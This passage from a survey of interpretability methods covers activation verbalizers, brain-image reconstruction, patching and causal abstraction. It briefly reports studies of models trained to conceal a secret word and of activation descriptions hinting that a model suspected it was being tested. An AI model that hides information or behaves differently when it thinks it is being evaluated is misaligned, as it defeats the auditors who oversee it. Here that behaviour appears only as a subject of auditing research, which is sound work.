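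In Denamganaï's test with closely matched alternatives, an oracle's answers gave a gain of 19%, so they did not solve the problem either. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists invented and vague answers among the main faults of current oracles. It also describes a difficulty in evaluating them called text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the original text from the activation and then answers from that text.

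### What the describing model already knew

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tests whether such decoders reveal anything that a language model couldn't infer from the target's input alone. It examines two earlier methods: Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a language model without training it further, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains the model on questions and answers about activations.

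Earlier studies had evaluated these methods with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to a model that received the input text but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this text-only model answered 64% correctly on average, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes answered 38% correctly. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model beat both methods. Li and colleagues also trained a program to recover the input text from the activations. Answering from the recovered text worked about as well as LIT on most of the questions, so recovering the input text could explain LIT's results.

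They then needed facts that only the target knew, so they trained it on biographies of invented people with invented tastes and countries. They varied whether the target and the describing model had learned about these people. These are the average scores over six questions, such as each person's favourite food:

| Target knows the people | Describing model knows them | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
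| Yes | No | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 35% | 24% |
| No | Yes | 37% | 27% |

The describing model did just as well when the target had learned nothing about the people, so its answers must have come from its own knowledge or from guessing. Guessing was easier in the last two rows, where each question had at most ten possible answers. In another version, the invented people had realistic names, but Li and colleagues shuffled their attributes so that a name was no longer a clue to attributes such as country. The describing model's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

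Newer decoders have had some success recovering information that the text doesn't state. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Verbalizers that had learned only from the original models named the word at 14–27% of positions. The text did contain the hints, though, so a verbalizer might have recovered them and guessed the word.

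Bazzani and Mossing provide stronger evidence. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's age group, historical period or native language, using 32 different wordings of the request. With nearly every wording, it was more accurate when reading descriptions of its own activations than when reading the text. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 could infer these things better from the text alone, so the information was in the text. But the descriptions revealed information that was in Qwen's activations but that Qwen could not report when asked.

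### Pictures that the scan did not contain

Brain researchers have run into the same problem with images. A typical system for reconstructing what a person saw uses a translator to convert a brain scan into the features that an artificial network uses to represent pictures, and a generator to turn those features into an image. By 2023, researchers were using generators that could make a photorealistic picture from a short text description, and their reconstructions looked very good.

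In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues examined two of these systems. Both had learned from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain scans recorded while people looked at photographs. The photographs fell into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis, and the training and test photographs came from the same groups. On another dataset, with different groups for training and testing, the reconstructions were still realistic but much less accurate. The systems reconstructed simple geometric shapes as realistic scenes.

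Shirakawa and colleagues next scrambled the test scans by shuffling the values at each location in the brain, which destroyed any information about the picture. One of the original studies had generated five images per scan and displayed the one most similar to the true picture. When the researchers selected images the same way, they obtained convincing reconstructions from the scrambled scans.

The translator was part of the problem. Such systems often use linear regression, and its prediction for a new scan is always a weighted sum of the training examples:

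ŷ = Σ mᵢ yᵢ,

where yᵢ are the features of training picture i and mᵢ is a weight calculated from the scan. If the training pictures cover only a few subjects, the prediction can only mix those subjects. When the researchers left out one group, such as skiing, the translator often failed to place any picture from that group correctly. Even with every group included, its predicted features almost never matched the test picture better than all 8,859 training pictures.

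The generator had a separate fault. When the researchers gave it the true picture's features, which a perfect translator would have produced, it made an image of the right subject that looked different from the original. Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the systems mostly classified each scan into a familiar category and then hallucinated the details. An older method with a weaker generator made less realistic images but reproduced the main shapes in both datasets, so the scans contained visual detail that the newer systems failed to use.

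*Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (2025) warns about the same kind of spurious reconstruction. According to *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, the output drifts toward a typical picture of the category as the brain signal weakens but remains just as realistic. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) suggests testing which of 100 candidate pictures a reconstruction matches. If the candidates are similar enough, a genuine reconstruction should match the right one about 90% of the time, and a spurious one about 1% of the time.

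### A test for what the decoder read

The simplest control is to give the decoder the wrong state. If the output is just as accurate, its accuracy doesn't depend on having the right one. The scrambled scans are one such control. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) swaps activations to check that a decoder's ranking of possible concepts changes with them.

A decoder can pass this test and still supply the answer from its own training. Suppose an activation contains only the name Alice, and the decoder learned in training that Alice likes curry and what Bob likes to eat. If we swap in an activation that contains only the name Bob, the decoder will name Bob's favourite food instead. Its answer depends on the activation, even though neither activation contains any information about food.

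To rule this out, we can change the fact without changing anything else the decoder could use to guess it. We train two copies of the target on biographies of the same invented people. For each person, a coin toss decides which copy learns that they like curry and which learns that they like pizza. Both copies then read the same sentence, which names the person but no food, and the same decoder describes each copy's activation. Finally, a judge who doesn't know the result of the coin toss reads both descriptions and decides which came from the copy that learned "curry". Because the sentence and the decoder are the same, the judge can do reliably better than 50% only if the activations differ in a way that the decoder can read.

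In information theory, this quantity is I(Y; Z | C), where Y is the fact, Z is the pair of descriptions and C is everything we kept the same. Lässig used Fano's inequality for the digit networks. Here it shows that if the judge is right with probability A, the descriptions supply at least 1 − h(A) bits about each coin toss. An accuracy of 90% means at least 0.53 bits out of 1, and 70% means at least 0.12. With 20 invented people, a judge who guessed would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time. The test can't work for a question such as which currency the United States uses, because C already determines the answer.

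Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, did something similar with models that conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activation from the altered model's and had a verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the altered models. If both models process the same text, the subtraction removes whatever they represent in the same way, so the verbalizer is much less likely to guess the word from hints in the text.

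We can't train two copies of a person, but we can show someone pictures that share a subject and differ in a detail chosen at random, such as whether a giraffe faces left or right. The generator can draw either giraffe equally well, so it can get the direction right consistently only by using the scan. The researchers would have to keep the first image it produces for each scan rather than the best of five.

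If a decoder fails, two further checks can help locate the fault. A labelled probe can test whether the state contains the fact at all, and giving the generator or reconstructor the correct input shows whether it could have produced the right output. Denamganaï used a probe to study whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer. The probe could tell from the activation, but the verbalizer's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

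An auditor usually wants to know about states that nobody can assign at random, such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations suggested this suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of various tests to make them more realistic, such descriptions tended to become less common. But the rewriting changed the text as well as any suspicion the model might have had, and Šekrst and Geld point out that the result would be the same if the state only tracked how artificial a prompt looked.

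## What intervening on the system adds

Someone with access to the network can keep the prompt fixed and change the internal state directly. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides methods for interpreting networks into those that only observe the network and those that alter it. Most of the methods described so far only observe, so they can show that a state carries information but not that the system uses it.

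A very small network illustrates the problem. It copies its input x into two units, a and b, and its output is

y = 1 × a + 0 × b.

If the input x is 3, then units a and b and the output y are all 3. Both units correlate perfectly with the output, and a probe can read x from either, so recordings alone cannot show which unit the network uses. If we set b to 10, the output stays at 3, but if we set a to 10, the output becomes 10, so the network uses a. Statisticians write p(y | b) for the distribution of y when we observe a value of b, and p(y | do(b)) for its distribution when we set b to that value.

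### Removing, copying and swapping states

The simplest intervention is ablation, which disables a component, usually by setting its activity to zero or to its average. Jonas and Kording did this to the transistors of their chip. Ablation can show that a system needs a component for some task, but it reveals little about what the component represents. Cutting the chip's power supply, for example, would also have stopped all three games. Ablation can also miss components that matter, because other parts of a language model sometimes take over for a disabled one.

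Activation patching replaces a state with one from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, give an example:

1. Run a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite that component's activation with the saved one.
3. See whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

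If it does, the saved activation contains something that determines the answer. That could be the city itself or the name of the landmark, which later layers use to look up the city.

An interchange intervention is the same operation, used to test a specific hypothesis. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) take an algorithm that the network might be using and match each of its intermediate results to a location in the network. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and the network. If the two always give the same answer after a swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of these interventions.

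The paper's example is a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network adds x and y first, stores the subtotal at a location L, and then adds z. For the input (1, 2, 3), the hypothesized algorithm gets a subtotal of 3 and an answer of 6. For (4, 5, 6), the subtotal is 9. If we run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) but replace its subtotal with 9, it answers 9 + 3 = 12. To test the hypothesis, we run the network on (1, 2, 3), overwrite the state at L with the one from (4, 5, 6), and check whether the network also answers 12.

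A single swap is weak evidence. Each digit of (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than the corresponding digit of (1, 2, 3), so the network would also answer 12 if L held y + z or x + z. A state from (5, 5, 9) would separate these possibilities:

| What L holds | Answer with the state from (4, 5, 6) | Answer with the state from (5, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 10 |
| y | 9 | 9 |
| z | 9 | 12 |
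| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

Even an answer of 13 does not show that the network has added x and y, because L might hold both digits separately. To find out, we would have to swap only part of L and see whether we could replace one digit without the other.

Researchers test many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge how two sentences are logically related. A version of BERT that was right 88% of the time partly matched an algorithm that combines the sentences phrase by phrase. A less successful network that was right 46% of the time showed no such structure.

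Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and tested several algorithms on each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. In between, every hypothesis about a partial sum was right for only some of the swaps, though x + y did best. (When GPT-2 processes the second number, it cannot yet see the third.)

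The hypothesis that the model stores the whole total fitted every layer perfectly, even the early layers where the numbers were still separate. This happened because replacing everything that affects the answer always produces the other input's answer. A perfect score is therefore informative only if the hypothesis divides the computation into steps that could have failed the test.

### Patching a single direction

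A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so researchers often swap part of an activation rather than the activity of particular neurons. As *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains, they convert the activation into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and convert back. The conversion is usually a rotation, which a program can learn by adjusting it until swaps produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which concludes that the language model Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, describes a search of this kind.

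The algorithm's predictions play the same role here as labels do for a probe, and the search may find any direction that gives the right answers. Makelov and colleagues show how this can mislead, using a network with three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

The network copies its input to its output through h₃. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

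Suppose the input is 1, so h is (1, 0, 1), and we patch in part of the state for an input of 5, which is (5, 0, 5). Replacing h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. To patch along a direction v of length 1, we use

h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v,

where h′ is the state from the other input. If v points equally along the first two units, this gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has worked perfectly without touching h₃. It used the difference in the first unit to switch on the second, creating a pathway that the network never uses on its own.

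The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John giving something to an unnamed person, GPT-2 should continue with "Mary", so it has to keep track of which name is repeated. Makelov and colleagues searched a block of neurons that earlier research had found to contribute little, looking for a direction that carried the names' positions. Patching along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output. Replacing the block's whole activation slightly increased the preference, although we would expect it to reduce the preference at least as much as patching the direction did if the block normally carried the information.

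A direction in the residual stream, the part of the model that accumulates the output of every layer, passed the same test. Patching along this direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. With the ineffective part of the direction removed, the reduction was 127.5%.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the genuine pathway in the three-unit network fails this test too. After the ineffective part of the h₃ direction is removed, the output in the example rises only to 1.8 instead of 5. However, the paper's calculation uses the remaining part at its reduced length. If we rescale that part to length 1, the output is 5, but the same is true for the misleading direction, because removing the ineffective part from either direction leaves the same line, (0, 2, 1). The test therefore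 cannot distinguish the two directions in this network.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their example, since rotating the coordinates of the hidden units would swap the two directions' roles. They argue that it is not artificial in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to combine different components. Wu and colleagues are also unconvinced by the GPT-2 result, because the patch along the suspect direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply, in effect, that several components contribute to the answer, so one that shifts the odds this much is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

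### Too little evidence or too many mechanisms

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit the same network. Underspecification means the observations are not enough to choose between the explanations, as when every ripe apple in an experiment is red. Overdetermination means the system contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone.

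Suppose a network copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If we disable one unit by setting it to 0, the output is still correct because the other unit still holds a copy of X. A researcher who keeps removing parts until the network fails will conclude that the mechanism is A alone or B alone, depending on which one they remove first. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable.

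We can instead set A to 1 when the input is 0. The output becomes 1, so A matters. The same test on B shows that B matters too. Adding interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, though, backup pathways may operate only in some situations, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them. When several explanations fit the evidence (underspecification), *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the kinds of explanation one will accept.

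*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the explanations that fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is 1.

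They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still gave the right answers when everything else was removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation such as AND or OR. On average, 535.8 different interpretations fitted each circuit, for a total of 45,543. They also started from two algorithms and looked for ways to match either one to the network. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. These counts exclude explanations that differ only by swapping the labels 0 and 1.

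The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 for networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 for networks with five. It fell when a network had to compute several logical operations at once, perhaps because less of the network was unused. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one perfect match with an algorithm, and none had only one circuit interpretation.

These networks are tiny, and the problem may not be as severe in large language models. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They point out that we may not need a unique explanation if we only want to predict or control a system. Uniqueness matters more if we want to know what a particular neuron represents, since one explanation may treat the neuron as AND and another as OR.

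### Matching any algorithm to any network

The searches for directions described above translated activations with rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what would happen if the translation could be any reversible function. They proved that we can then match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it, with perfect interchange accuracy. The proof makes five assumptions:

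- It must be possible to number the inputs in a list, as it is for all finite texts.
- Different inputs must produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, some state must lead to each possible output.
- The network must have enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.
- The network must perform the task correctly.

The second and third assumptions explain most of the result. If every input leaves a distinct state, a sufficiently complicated translation can recover the input from the state and compute the intermediate results the algorithm requires. After a swap, it can select a state that leads to the algorithm's answer. The translation itself therefore carries out the algorithm, whatever the network was doing. Like the invented relations in Newman's objection, such a translation is always available, so we learn nothing about the particular network by finding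 one.

Their experiments also covered networks that cannot do the task, to which the theorem does not apply. Using the same task as Makelov and colleagues, with two names in a sentence, they tried to match language models to an algorithm that finds the repeated name and answers with the other. With a flexible translation, the interchange accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Untrained networks had caused similar trouble for probes, but researchers had adopted this method partly to avoid the weaknesses of probes.

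The obvious reply is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations, and some evidence supports this. As one model learned the task, the accuracy of the best linear translation rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the most complex translation was almost perfect throughout. However, the linear translation was sometimes more accurate than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear translations.

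Allowing only linear translations can also change what researchers conclude about where a network stores something. In a small network trained to compare pairs of items, certain intermediate results seemed hard to find in the third layer when researchers used linear translations, but they found them in every layer with a nonlinear one. An observer who allows only linear translations is assuming that the code is linear, and the intervention itself cannot supply this prior knowledge about the code's form.

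Testing a learned translation on new cases is useful whatever restriction is placed on it. When Sutter and colleagues tested one on sentences with names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. The translation had apparently memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a general mechanism in the model.

### What one experiment can support

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often draw stronger conclusions than their experiments allow. They separate three kinds of question, using an AI model that sometimes refuses harmful requests:

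| Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Does this state correlate with refusal? | An observer can predict refusal from the state | The model uses the state to refuse |
| Does changing the state change how often the model refuses? | Changing the state affects refusal on the kinds of prompts tested | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of prompts |
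| Would changing the state have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | The change would have caused refusal in this case | The same is true of other prompts |

A researcher can often answer the third question by rerunning the network on the same prompt with the state changed, which is impossible with a moment in a person's life. To generalise the result to other prompts, the researcher also needs evidence about the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues describe a common failure in which disabling a circuit suppresses a behaviour in the original tests but not on different prompts.

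An intervention also involves many practical choices, such as what to replace a disabled state with and how to measure the effect. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested how much these choices matter by varying seven choices in a search for the circuit GPT-2 uses in the task with two names. Every option came from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations tested, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program then converted each circuit into a short statement about whether it was mainly in the early, middle or late layers and how widespread it was.

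Two combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, described a widespread circuit in the early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, described a small circuit in the late layers. Always using the same measure of success reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by which layers they were in, the disagreement was 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The searches therefore found some real structure, but two competent researchers still could not rely on reaching the same conclusion.

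Overdetermination could explain part of this, since a model with several equivalent circuits might yield a different one each time. But equivalent circuits should succeed and fail on the same sentences, and these circuits agreed barely more often than their overall accuracy would predict. The median pair shared only 4% of their connections. Mahale studied only one small model and one task, and one measure of success is overrepresented in the results. It accounted for a quarter of the planned combinations but about half of those that produced a circuit.

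### Relabellings that no intervention can detect

An intervention can distinguish a state the system uses from one that merely accompanies it, and a varied enough set of interventions can reveal backup mechanisms. But interventions cannot remove a symmetry that applies to the whole system, including its inputs and outputs, so no experiment of this kind could rule out Putnam's shuffle.

In the addition network, for example, Geiger and colleagues could predict an answer of 12 because they knew which digit each input stood for and how to read the output. Suppose an observer knows only that the network adds digits, and sees the digits as ten unfamiliar symbols and the possible totals, 0 to 27, as 28 others. The observer can swap any state and test any combination of symbols.

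Suppose the observer's reading is backwards, so that every digit d looks like 9 − d and every total t looks like 27 − t. The sum 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 becomes 8 + 7 + 6 = 21, which is also correct. In the swap that should give 12, the observer sees a subtotal of 5 + 4 = 9 added to 6 and, as expected, an answer of 15. Every other sum and swap works too, so no experiment inside the network can show that the reading is backwards. If someone tells the observer which symbol means 0, the observer can rule out the backwards reading without another intervention.
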